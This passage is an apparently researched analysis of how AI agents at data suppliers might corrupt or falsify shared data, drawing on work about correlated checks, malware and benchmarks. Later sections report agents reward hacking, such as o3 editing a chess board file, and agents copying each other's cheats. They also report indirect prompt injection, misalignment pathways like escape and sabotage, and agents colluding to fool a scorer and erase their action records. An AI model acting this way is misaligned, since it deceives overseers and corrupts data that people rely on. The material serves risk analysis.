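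In a longer version of the paper, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) described practical obstacles to such an attack. An attacker would have to know the grid's current layout, which changes often and is normally available only in control centres, and would need access to meters that are mostly in guarded places. Experienced operators might also notice that something was wrong. The proof used a simplified, linear model of the grid, which is less accurate for large systems. Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, have since shown that the limit also applies to the full nonlinear equations. Residual tests are still the main detection method, and Xiao and Weng recommend adding other kinds of defence.

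An agent at a data supplier would face fewer obstacles than an attacker on a power grid, because its ordinary work might include reading the formula and writing to the tables. The supplier's data is also less tightly constrained than the grid's, where physics ties each meter reading to its neighbours. Almost nothing in a credit file would contradict a balance of $1,900 in place of $1,200.

*Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation*, a reply to the 2009 paper, shows that protecting a set of "basic measurements", just enough readings to work out all the unknowns, is necessary and sufficient to detect such errors in the linear model. If nobody can tamper with those readings, a false reading elsewhere has to contradict them.

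The ledger has three unknown balances, so its basic set has three figures. Suppose the writer cannot change the balances of Loans B and C or the total. Loan A must then be $4,000 − $800 − $2,000 = $1,200, and any other value fails the check. If only B and C were protected, the writer could still change Loan A and the total together and pass the check. The grid model has 300 unknowns, so it needs at least 300 protected readings, about 27% of its 1,122. Choosing the best readings to protect in a large grid takes a lot of computation, and *Strategic protection against data injection attacks on power grids* (2011) proposes a faster method.

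The defence takes the least work where many measurements overlap. A grid can leave almost three quarters of its readings unprotected because the rest determine them. A supplier could protect balances by having each borrower's bank sign them, but protecting only a basic set would save very little work. In a file with 1,000 unrelated balances and one total, that set contains 1,000 of the 1,001 figures.

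## Why a second check can repeat the first one's error

A wrong value that passes every test on a single set of data can still be caught by comparing it with the result of a second check. The lender that received a score of 655 could buy another bureau's score, hire an auditor to recalculate the first one, or ask an AI model to review the borrower's file. The fourth premise, that small changes escape notice, therefore also depends on how often second checks miss the same errors as the first.

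### Independent and shared misses

Two checks are independent if the second is equally likely to miss an error whether or not the first missed it. A common-cause error is a single fault that makes several supposedly separate checks fail together. Nuclear engineers have worried about such faults for decades, because a plant's backup pumps are useless if one cause stops them all. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, date the nuclear industry's first guideline on the subject to 1975.

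Suppose three checks each miss 10% of the errors in a supplier's data. If they are independent, all three miss the same error only 0.1% of the time:

10% × 10% × 10% = 0.1%

Now suppose that a fifth of each check's misses have a shared cause, such as a false balance in a record that all three use. Out of 10,000 errors, each check still misses 1,000, but 200 of these are the same for all three. Each check also misses 800 of the other 9,800 for unrelated reasons, and by chance all three miss about five of the same ones. About 205 errors, or about 2%, therefore go undetected, which is about 20 times as many as with independent checks.

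| Number of checks | Errors that escape all of them, if independent | Errors that escape all of them, if a fifth of misses share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 265 |
| 3 | 10 | 205 |
| 4 | 1 | 200 |

A fourth check catches nine of the ten remaining errors if the checks are independent, but only five of the remaining 205 if they share a cause of error. In the second case, the supplier would do better to remove that cause than to pay for more checks.

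### Programs written separately

Software engineers hoped to get independent checks by having several people write the same program separately. A computer runs all the versions and accepts the majority's answer, a method called N-version programming. By the mid-1980s, Airbus was using two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps on the wings of its A310.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether programs written separately from the same specification fail independently. Working alone, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those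 of a thoroughly tested reference program.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst was right in 99% of cases. However, two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases. Going by the study's test statistic, independent failures would have produced about 126 such cases. In two of the 1,255, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student tested for only one of these angles. The shared faults in the preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities, so having the same teachers doesn't explain them. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others and lead different people to make the same mistake. Testing might also remove the unusual mistakes and leave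 the common ones. If so, a supplier that tests its software well would have fewer errors, but its checkers would share a larger proportion of those that remained.

Knight and Leveson responded to critics of their experiment in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, where they accused some advocates of the method of misdescribing their work. They had tested only one small problem, and they argued that several versions together may be less reliable than they would be if their failures were independent. They did not conclude that using several versions is useless.

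*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. It combined 23 models from several companies with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the 200 tests. On a million cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with an expected 115. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

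Voting still reduced failures on average, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three that took a majority vote. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 11,844 never failed, but the other 5,452 failed about 416 times each, slightly more often than the average single program. In those groups, at least two programs shared a fault and outvoted the third. An organisation that chose three programs would have had about a two in three chance of eliminating the failures it could observe, and otherwise would have gained little or nothing.

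### A recalculation that gives the same wrong answer

The students' shared faults were accidental, but an attacker can create one on purpose. *fast16* (2026), a report by the security company SentinelOne's research arm, SentinelLABS, describes malware from 2005 that altered the results of engineering simulations. The malware stayed inactive on a Windows computer until an engineer ran certain software, then changed the calculations as they ran.

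An engineer who doubted a result could normally repeat the calculation on a second computer. SentinelLABS notes that this would have foiled the sabotage if fast16 had not been able to copy itself to other machines on the same network. It did so using weak or default administrator passwords, so a colleague's computer was likely to give the same wrong answer. It avoided machines with any of 18 security products and was designed not to leave the local network.

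In April, SentinelLABS could only list three programs that the fast16 malware might have targeted. Separately, Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* suggested that one of them, LS-DYNA, was probably a target, but lacked solid evidence. In May, Symantec's *Fast16* confirmed LS-DYNA and a second program, AUTODYN. Engineers use both to simulate events such as car crashes and explosions. Fast16 interfered only with simulations of high explosives, and most of its routines waited until the simulated material reached a density of 30 grams per cubic centimetre. According to Symantec, uranium reaches that density only when an implosion device compresses it, so the malware was almost certainly meant to sabotage nuclear weapons research.

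Some of the errors were large, although SentinelLABS called them small but systematic. One routine left the pressure in the uranium correct at a density of 30, then reduced it linearly as density rose, towards 1% of the true value at 60. At 33, a density that Symantec tested, the displayed pressure would have been about 10% too low. Another routine cut its output to a tenth of the true value. David Albright, a physicist who studies nuclear programmes, said in Zetter Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* that engineers would probably not have found it unusual for values to be 1% to 5% too low. Symantec thinks an expert might have noticed larger changes, because fast16 altered one value and left related ones alone.

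The engineers seem to have noticed something. Fast16 can handle up to ten versions of the simulation software, and the attackers seem to have added support for an older version after a newer one. Symantec's analysts suggest that the engineers blamed the software and went back to the older version, and that the attackers then targeted that version too. If so, the attackers defeated two reasonable checks: using a different computer and using a different version of the software.

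The attackers and the target can only be inferred. Albright believes the target was Iran, because of the timing, the access required and the focus on uranium, but he can't exclude North Korea or possibly Syria. The name fast16 also appears in a leaked US National Security Agency list, with an instruction to the agency's operators to leave that program alone, which suggests that the United States or an ally wrote it. Schneier (2026), in *Fast16 Malware*, judged it "almost certainly state-sponsored, probably US in origin". Nobody has shown publicly which simulations fast16 changed or what the engineers did with the results. Albright doubts that the false figures ever reached a real device, and thinks the aim was to waste the engineers' time.

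Unlike the five incidents described earlier, fast16 was both deliberate and covert, but it attacked the computers of individual organisations, not a supplier with many customers. The equivalent at the invented credit-score supplier would be an agent that changed the scoring formula both in the live system and in the copy that the supplier's staff use to recalculate scores.

### A count that the supplier did not control

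The Surgisphere affair shows that a comparison with an unrelated source can expose bad data, even when only the supplier can inspect it. In May 2020, The Lancet published a study of about 96,000 Covid-19 patients in 671 hospitals, which linked the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine to a higher risk of death. Three days later, the World Health Organization paused its trial of the drug. All of the study's data came from Surgisphere, a small American company whose chief executive was a co-author.

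Surgisphere wouldn't release the hospital records, so other researchers compared the published totals with public figures. The study counted 73 deaths in its Australian hospitals by 21 April, but The Guardian pointed out that all of Australia had recorded only 67 by then. The company replied that it had put an Asian hospital in the Australian group by mistake. More than 100 researchers raised other problems in an open letter. For example, the company's African hospitals would have needed detailed electronic records on about a quarter of the continent's known cases.

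On 4 June, the three authors from outside the company retracted the study because Surgisphere had refused to give independent reviewers the full data, so they could no longer vouch for it. The same day, the New England Journal of Medicine retracted another study based on Surgisphere's data. Two leading journals had reviewed work that relied on the database, but neither review included the underlying records.

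The comparison worked because health authorities had counted deaths independently of Surgisphere and because the reported figure was impossible, since five hospitals can't have more deaths than the whole country. If the study had reported 37 Australian deaths, the national total wouldn't have contradicted it, even if the figure were false. A public total can therefore expose a careless fabrication but would rarely expose a small change to real data, and there is no public total to check a single credit score against.

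### AI models that make the same mistakes

Many organisations now use one AI model to check another's work, because models are cheaper and faster than human reviewers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested on a large scale whether different models make different mistakes. They counted how often two models chose the same answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong.

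In a set of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random among the wrong answers. In a set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for guessing. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A buyer who picks the two most accurate models on the market may therefore get two checkers whose remaining errors are unusually similar.

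Some of this agreement is to be expected, because people who write multiple-choice questions try to make one of the wrong answers tempting. Random guessing is therefore a low standard of comparison. The measure also leaves out how often both models are wrong, which is what matters for a check.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) comes closer to that question. Nine models judged the same items, and all nine were wrong on 51 of them, about 5%. Independent errors would have produced less than one such item. The paper converts the correlation between the models' errors into an effective number of independent judges. For *k* judges with an average correlation of *r*, the formula is:

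effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. A hundred judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to only 2.5. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a lower correlation among ten models, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Two models that differed only in the random starting point of their training had more similar errors than the average pair, but changing the model family or the wording of the instructions didn't remove the shared errors.

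A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), for 98.4% of the questions, at least one of 15 models gave the right answer. The majority was right on 84.3%, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, so the right answer often lost the vote.

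A checker from a different model family might seem to be the solution. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 models that judged whether claims were true. If two models accept false claims at rates *p* and *q*, and their errors have a correlation of *r*, the share of false claims that both accept is:

joint misses = p × q + r × √(p(1 − p)) × √(q(1 − q))

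In one of their tests, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. For two models that each accept 10% of false claims, the formula predicts that this would reduce joint misses from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving both error rates to 5% while leaving the correlation at 0.36 would reduce them further, to 2.0%. The measured benefit of mixing families was small and inconsistent. Joint misses were 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them by one method, but 8.4% within and 8.9% across by another.

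Letting a model check its own answers is a bad idea. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models check wrong answers that the same six models had written to questions about medical images, without telling them which model wrote each answer. After adjusting for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each writer's errors were, the paper found that every model was more likely to accept its own errors than the other models' errors.

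Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, which tested how well models check long research reports and records of coding work against specific requirements. On a measure of accuracy that gives met and unmet requirements equal weight, the best models scored 94.7% on the reports and 89.4% on the coding records, close to the human annotators' averages of 94.5% and 90.5%. Majority voting also improved accuracy, though each extra vote added less. Misconceptions may affect a model less when it checks a stated requirement against a document than when it answers a question from memory. If so, a supplier should ask its checking model whether a score follows from a given file and formula, rather than whether the score seems right.

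### When the evidence itself is wrong

The models in those studies mostly reached wrong answers from correct material. An agent at a data supplier may instead reason well from a false figure. In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) gave data-analysis agents small tables, tools to query them, and questions such as which store had the highest revenue. In half of the runs, a program between the agent and the tool changed the result, for example by reporting store B's $450,000 as store A's. There was no error message, and the table itself remained correct.

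Three kinds of agent running a GPT model completed 92% to 99% of 118 tasks when their tools were accurate, but their success rates fell by 26 to 39 percentage points when the tools' results were altered. Many of the agents passed the errors on to the user, though they hadn't introduced them.

A second attempt helped greatly if it could reach correct data. In one comparison with a different model, Claude Haiku 4.5, the agent succeeded 89% of the time with a single attempt and 100% of the time when it redid the task from the beginning. Telling the second attempt to verify the first answer had no clear advantage over redoing the task. However, the program had altered only the first result, so a second query usually returned correct data.

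Tao and Yin then controlled what the second attempt could see, using 24 tasks on public data that they ran twice each. When the second attempt received correct evidence, the agents got 48 of 48 answers right by starting again and 47 of 48 by reviewing their earlier work. When all the relevant evidence was false, they got none right by either method. The instruction to be careful made almost no difference.

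The tests were simple, with tables of no more than 12 rows in the main set and errors that the researchers had designed to change the answer. Production systems may offer more clues that something is wrong, but they may also offer fewer ways to recover. Tao and Yin left the original table intact, but if someone changes a borrower's balance in the supplier's own database, every later query returns the false figure, which corresponds to the test in which the agents got nothing right.

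### Source, code, operator and model

In its guidance on nuclear plants, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission groups components that are likely to fail from the same cause. These components usually have the same purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. Similarly, two checks on data may repeat the same error if they share a source, code, an operator or an AI model. An operator is anyone who can change the check, including an agent with write access.

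The car lender has several ways to check the score of 655, and each shares something different with the supplier's original calculation:

| Second check | Source | Code | Operator | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier reruns its program | Same | Same | Same | Same, if a model is involved |
| Another AI agent at the supplier reviews the file | Same | Possibly different | Same | Possibly the same |
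| Outside auditor recalculates the score | Same, if the auditor uses the supplier's file | Different only if the auditor writes its own | Different | Possibly the same |
| Second bureau scores the borrower | Often the same banks | Different | Different | Possibly the same |
| Lender looks at the borrower's bank statement | The bank's own record | No scoring code | Different | None, if a person reads it |

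A check needs to be independent only of the part of the process that went wrong. An auditor who recalculates a score from a falsified balance repeats the error, even with separate code, staff and models, but a loan officer with the bank statement would see that the balance is false. If an agent has changed the formula instead, the statement won't reveal the error, because its balances match the supplier's file, and separately written code is the better check.

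The lender doesn't know which kind of error to expect, so it would need several checks. Most of the cheap ones start from the supplier's copy of the data, so the fourth premise is strongest when someone alters that copy.

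## How and why AI agents alter the data they handle

The fifth premise is that AI agents make small changes to shared data, by error or by design. This premise holds only if agents have write access to the data and something leads them to misuse it.

An AI agent can alter data by mistake, or falsify it as a shortcut to finishing its task. A person can also direct it to change the data. In principle, an agent could also do so to pursue an aim that nobody gave it. The cause affects how easily anyone can find the changes. For example, a mistake in a credit-scoring formula changes every borrower's score, while someone targeting particular borrowers would change only theirs.

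### How much agents can already write

An AI agent can alter data by changing the records themselves or the code that produces them. Most public statistics for 2026 are about changes to the code.

In August, the AI developer Anthropic wrote that its model Claude produced a "large majority" of the code merged into the company's production codebases, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The document Benzinga quoted, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), lists reviews of proposed code changes among the safeguards that can block an agent. But when agents write most of a company's code, reviewers may have less time for each change, and the reviewer may be another model.

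Anthropic sells coding agents and so has a strong incentive to use them, and a credit bureau or a weather service probably uses them much less. Data suppliers don't seem to publish comparable figures. But pipeline companies are also adopting agents, and some, such as dbt Wizard, already write the transformations that turn customers' raw records into tables.

Evidence of direct access comes mainly from complaints. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects public posts by users whose agents misbehaved. Of its 3,607 reports, 237 involve unauthorised access and 49 involve misuse of credentials. Nobody has verified the reports, and a language model sorted them into categories. They also can't be used to estimate what share of agents have write access, because users whose agents behave well don't post about it. Still, they suggest that many people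 already run agents with enough permission to damage something they care about.

### How models damage documents by mistake

Measuring how often a model damages the data it edits is hard, because someone normally has to prepare a correct version of every edited document. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) avoids this by having a model make an edit and then reverse it. A perfect model would restore the original exactly, so any difference is an error.

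One of the documents is the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. The model splits it into separate files by type of expense. Then, in a new session without access to the original, it merges the files back into one ledger in date order. A human bookkeeper could do both tasks without changing any amounts.

The benchmark, DELEGATE-52, contains 310 sets of documents and tasks from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. The documents are real documents from the internet, each 2,000 to 5,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). The model also receives related documents that it doesn't need, as it might at work.

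For each field, a program converts the original and the restored document into structured data and scores how well they match. A recipe's score depends 40% on its ingredients, 40% on its steps and 20% on its tips. A model that writes 0.2 kg of butter instead of 200 g loses nothing, but one that writes 800 g loses a lot. Each trial chains ten of these round trips, which makes 20 edits. The three best of the 19 models kept this much of the content on average:

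| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |

Together they lost about 25% of the content by the end, and the average for all 19 models was about 50%.

The damage was less gradual than the averages suggest. In most round trips the models restored the document almost perfectly, but in a few they lost 10 to 30 points or more at once. These large failures account for about 80% of the total loss. Gemini 3.1 Pro had suffered at least one large failure in 6.5% of trials by the second edit and in 38.1% by the twentieth. A manager who found no faults in an agent's first few edits would therefore learn little about the rest of the job.

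Laban and colleagues also counted the items in each document, such as ingredients, before and after a round trip. They attributed any fall in the count to deletion and the remaining damage to corruption, meaning wrong content. The damage was mostly deletion in weaker models and mostly corruption in the strongest ones. A data supplier can easily count rows to catch deletion, but the count won't reveal a wrong amount in a remaining row. Better models may therefore make fewer errors but leave a larger share that the usual checks miss.

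Four OpenAI models scored about six points lower on average when they had tools to read files, write files and run code than when they had none. GPT 5.4 fell from 71.5% to 68.3%. Laban and colleagues describe their set-up as basic, so a better-designed agent might have done well. They also left out tasks that a short program could complete, such as sorting a spreadsheet, which is where tools help most. GPT 5.4 also did worse on longer documents, keeping 91.4% of a 1,000-token document after 20 edits but only 59.9% of a 10,000-token one.

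Python code was the main exception, as 17 of the 19 models could edit Python files and reverse the edits with almost no loss. Under the benchmark, a model counts as ready to work unsupervised in a field if it scores at least 98% after 20 edits. Even the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met that standard in only 11 of the 52 fields.

Newer models have since replaced the three leaders and probably lose much less. OpenAI's score on the benchmark rose from 14.7% to 71.5% in the 16 months between GPT 4o and GPT 5.4. DELEGATE-52 is therefore better evidence of how models damage documents than of how often current models do so.

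The exception for Python matters most for a shared data processor, because a supplier with 200 million credit records can't paste them into a model. Its agent would have to write a program to process them. This makes scattered errors less likely, but a faulty program can damage every file it processes. The Python test measured only whether models preserved existing code, not whether new code did what its user needed.

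Some small files at a large supplier are as exposed to alteration as the ones in the benchmark. The wrong heart-risk scores in England came from a list that matches one set of medical codes to another. A list like that fits easily into a model's working memory. If an agent reorganised it and dropped or altered one line, every patient with the condition on that line could get a wrong score.

### Deletions

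In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor, who had told it to make no changes. Lemkin noticed quickly, as people usually do when a table is deleted, and complained in public.

Reward Hacking in the Wild has collected 622 complaints about destructive actions, about 17% of its total, and only 87 about agents that faked a measurement. These counts don't reliably show how much more often agents destroy data than falsify it, because users notice a missing table at once but may never find out that a number is false, and so can't report it.

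Deletion is therefore a poor way to influence anyone's decisions, but it does show how much access an agent has. An agent that can delete a table of balances by mistake can usually also change a single balance in it. The reports also show that instructions are weak protection. Lemkin's agent deleted data that it had been told to leave alone but still had permission to delete.

### Cheating to finish a task

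Suppose the hypothetical credit-score supplier runs a nightly check that holds back all scores if more than 1% of the balances are missing. One night a bank's file arrives with gaps, and an agent has to get the check to pass. It could ask the bank for a new file, or it could fill the gaps with last month's balances and tell nobody.

The borrower owed $1,480 in May, which is 37% of her $4,000 limit, and $1,200 in June. Under the simplified formula used earlier, the old balance gives her this score:

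620 − 37 + 72 = 655

The check passes, the agent reports that it has finished, and the lender refuses her car loan. It is normal to fill a gap with last month's figure, but the agent should have marked it as an estimate in the record.

Researchers use the term reward hacking for cheating on a task to pass an automated check. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an early example, in which Palisade Research told models to win at chess against Stockfish, a program they could not beat. OpenAI's o3 directly edited the file that stored the board. It tampered with the game in 88% of its runs and never won fairly. An earlier model, o1-preview, attempted something similar in 36% of 123 runs.

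Newer models vary widely in how often they cheat. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It runs each of 20 models through 25 scenarios, and a model's score is the average share of runs in which it cheated. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

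| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in the table may be due to chance. The margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

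At these rates, if a supplier's agents met 1,000 situations like these in a month, they would cheat about eight times with the best model and 628 times with the worst. Real work would probably contain fewer opportunities to cheat than a test designed to find cheating, and many of the cheats would not affect customers' data. Still, the choice of model could change the number of falsified records by a large factor, and a lender cannot easily find out which model its supplier uses.

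Asking the agent afterwards is an unreliable check. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts a model as cheating in its cybersecurity tests if it goes outside the scope of the task or breaks an explicit rule. AISI used another model to look for cheating in the records of each test, and it treats the resulting rates as minimums because that monitor can miss cases. All five leading models in the study cheated, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When AISI asked them about it later, they described their behaviour as wrong less than half the time.

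Cheating can also spread from one agent to another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents worked in teams and could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When they knew that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated.

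Most agents still copied a cheat that was marked as rejected, and 34% cheated even after an AI reviewer had turned it down. Cheating also carried over to a different problem with an empty record, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

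These results weaken any estimate that treats each agent's cheating as independent. A supplier might have dozens of agents cleaning files from different banks and sharing a log. If one agent filled in missing balances with plausible old ones and the log recorded the job as complete, the others could adopt the method. The error would then appear in many banks' files, and a second agent with access to the log would be a poor checker. A lender comparing two borrowers' files from different banks would see nothing odd, because the gaps in both would have been filled in the same way.

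### People who direct an agent

Human direction requires the fewest new assumptions of the four causes. People falsified data for money and strategic advantage long before AI, as the developers of the fast16 malware did in 2005. An agent would mainly make falsification cheaper and easier to deny.

Without an agent, an employee who wanted to lower 20 borrowers' scores a month would have to choose plausible changes, edit each file and make related fields agree. An agent could do this in minutes. If an auditor later found one of the edits, the provenance record might list the agent as the author, and the employee could blame a software mistake. The employee's instruction to the agent would be the main evidence against them, so the supplier would need to store it where the employee couldn't delete it.

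The owner of a supplier could openly give the same instruction to its own staff or agents. The resulting data would keep its integrity in the narrow sense but still be inaccurate. An AI model might refuse an order to commit fraud, but an order to subtract seven points from 20 scores could equally be a legitimate correction, and the model may be unable to tell the difference.

An intruder could take over an agent by stealing a login or by hiding instructions in something that the agent reads. The second method is called indirect prompt injection. A bank's file might contain a free-text note about a customer, for example, and a criminal who could get a sentence into that note could try to make it look like an order from the supplier. The agent would then change data with its own valid permissions. (This differs from the case of an agent that reasons correctly from a false figure, because the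 hidden text changes what the agent is trying to do.)

Resistance to these attacks also varies by model. Faisal reports that in Gray Swan's tests, attackers given 15 attempts against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL succeeded 94.3% of the time. Google's newest Gemini models were among the most resistant, even though they cheat more often than OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest. A supplier that chose a model only for its low rate of cheating could therefore get one that outsiders can hijack more easily.

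Criminals are already trying to use agents against financial companies. Smith (2026), in *CyberCartel Pointed Claude and Grok Agents at 400+ Banks*, relays a report by the security company Straiker that a crime group built a system of several agents and aimed it at more than 400 banks. The account is second-hand, and Straiker sells protection against such attacks. Breaking into a bank is only the first step towards altering its records, and most thieves would rather take money or data.

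A more ambitious person could tamper with the model itself so that it served a hidden purpose at every organisation that used it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* covers this risk separately as "deliberately engineered misalignment" and rates it as low.

### Could an agent have aims of its own?

Finally, an agent might alter data to serve an aim that no developer, owner or user gave it. Researchers call a model misaligned if its aims conflict with those its developers intended. If a misaligned agent's aims included influencing governments or companies, it could in principle do so by altering their data, and it would have a reason to hide the changes.

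Anthropic has assessed this kind of risk in a series of reports. The February 2026 edition examined eight pathways by which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe (Anthropic describes each in its own chapter):

- doing safety research slightly badly across many projects
- sabotaging particular safety projects
- hiding back doors in code to help later models
- poisoning later models' training data
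- escaping from the company's control and operating independently
- running unnoticed on the company's own computers
- sabotaging research at other AI developers
- sabotaging decisions within major governments

The last of these is the closest to the claim about shared data, because a government's decisions depend on figures that an agent could alter. Bad advice or biased summaries might also influence those decisions. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a guide on the forum LessWrong, the August edition also has eight pathways and keeps the one about governments. The list covers dangers Anthropic thought worth examining, without estimating how likely each one is.

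The first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), concluded that the overall risk was "very low, but not fully negligible". A commentary for security specialists, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), noted that Anthropic had since raised its rating from "very low" to "low".

The August report gives several reasons for keeping the rating low. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. It expects little harm from the forms of misalignment it knows about. It thinks a model is very unlikely to have severe, undiscovered misalignment that appears in every context, partly because of its tests and its experience with earlier models. It also argues that monitoring and other safeguards would probably stop most attempts before they caused a catastrophe.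 Among the limitations, it acknowledges that models may be more capable of covert action, and more aware of being tested, than it believes.

A data supplier can draw only limited conclusions from this argument because the report is about catastrophes. Lowering 20 credit scores by seven points each would harm 20 people but need very little skill, so a model without strong covert capabilities could do it unnoticed. Influencing a major government through its data would be far harder, since the agent would have to know which figures mattered and keep them consistent with everything else officials could see.

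The other limit is that the safeguards are strongest inside Anthropic, where the company can monitor its own staff's agents. A credit bureau that uses Claude is an outside customer. The report argues that use by outside customers is less likely than internal use to lead to a catastrophe, but says only that the safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent one.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of these reports. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers a February report about Claude Opus 4.6, METR found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places. Its review of the August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), was more critical. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities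 were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

Jurkovic and colleagues described that review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages, though METR states that Anthropic removed none and that the conclusions did not change.

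If limited capability is the main reason for the low rating, the rating will become harder to defend as models improve. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

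### Looking for a real case

There seems to be no public case of an AI agent covertly altering shared data to pursue its own aim. The known incidents, most of them from tests, involve agents that overstepped their limits while working on an assigned task.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) is about a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately switched on internet access, and the model's cybersecurity safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations.

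Agents have also targeted data suppliers during ordinary work. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) found that agents looking up statistics tried to break into three public data providers, including an Australian government health website, after normal methods failed. The agents wanted to read the data and showed no sign of wanting to change it. Cable and colleagues found no evidence that the attempts succeeded, though their records were incomplete. The attempts matter for the fifth premise because they mean that an agent's permissions don't fully determine what it will try to reach.

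The incident closest to covert alteration happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had found a way to exchange messages, and they looked for ways to fool or tamper with the test's automated scorer. They also researched how to fake, edit or delete the records of their own actions, because they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they reached the answer. The agents meant to deceive, but their purpose was to pass the test, which makes this an extreme form of shortcut.

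The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that none has happened. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) described a search of about 481 million transcripts, the records of what its models had written and done. The search found four incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests, and no others of similar or greater severity. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four.

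The larger search first filtered transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and a model then reviewed the 9.2 million that matched. This was a sensible way to look for break-ins, but it could easily miss an agent that changed a balance from $1,200 to $1,480 in a database it was allowed to edit, because the agent would not need the internet to do so. Even if an investigator found the edit, the false balance would look the same whether the agent had miscopied it, guessed a missing value, obeyed an employee or acted for its own ends. Telling these apart would require a reliable record of the agent's instructions and reasoning. The agents in the July test were trying to learn how to change that kind of record.

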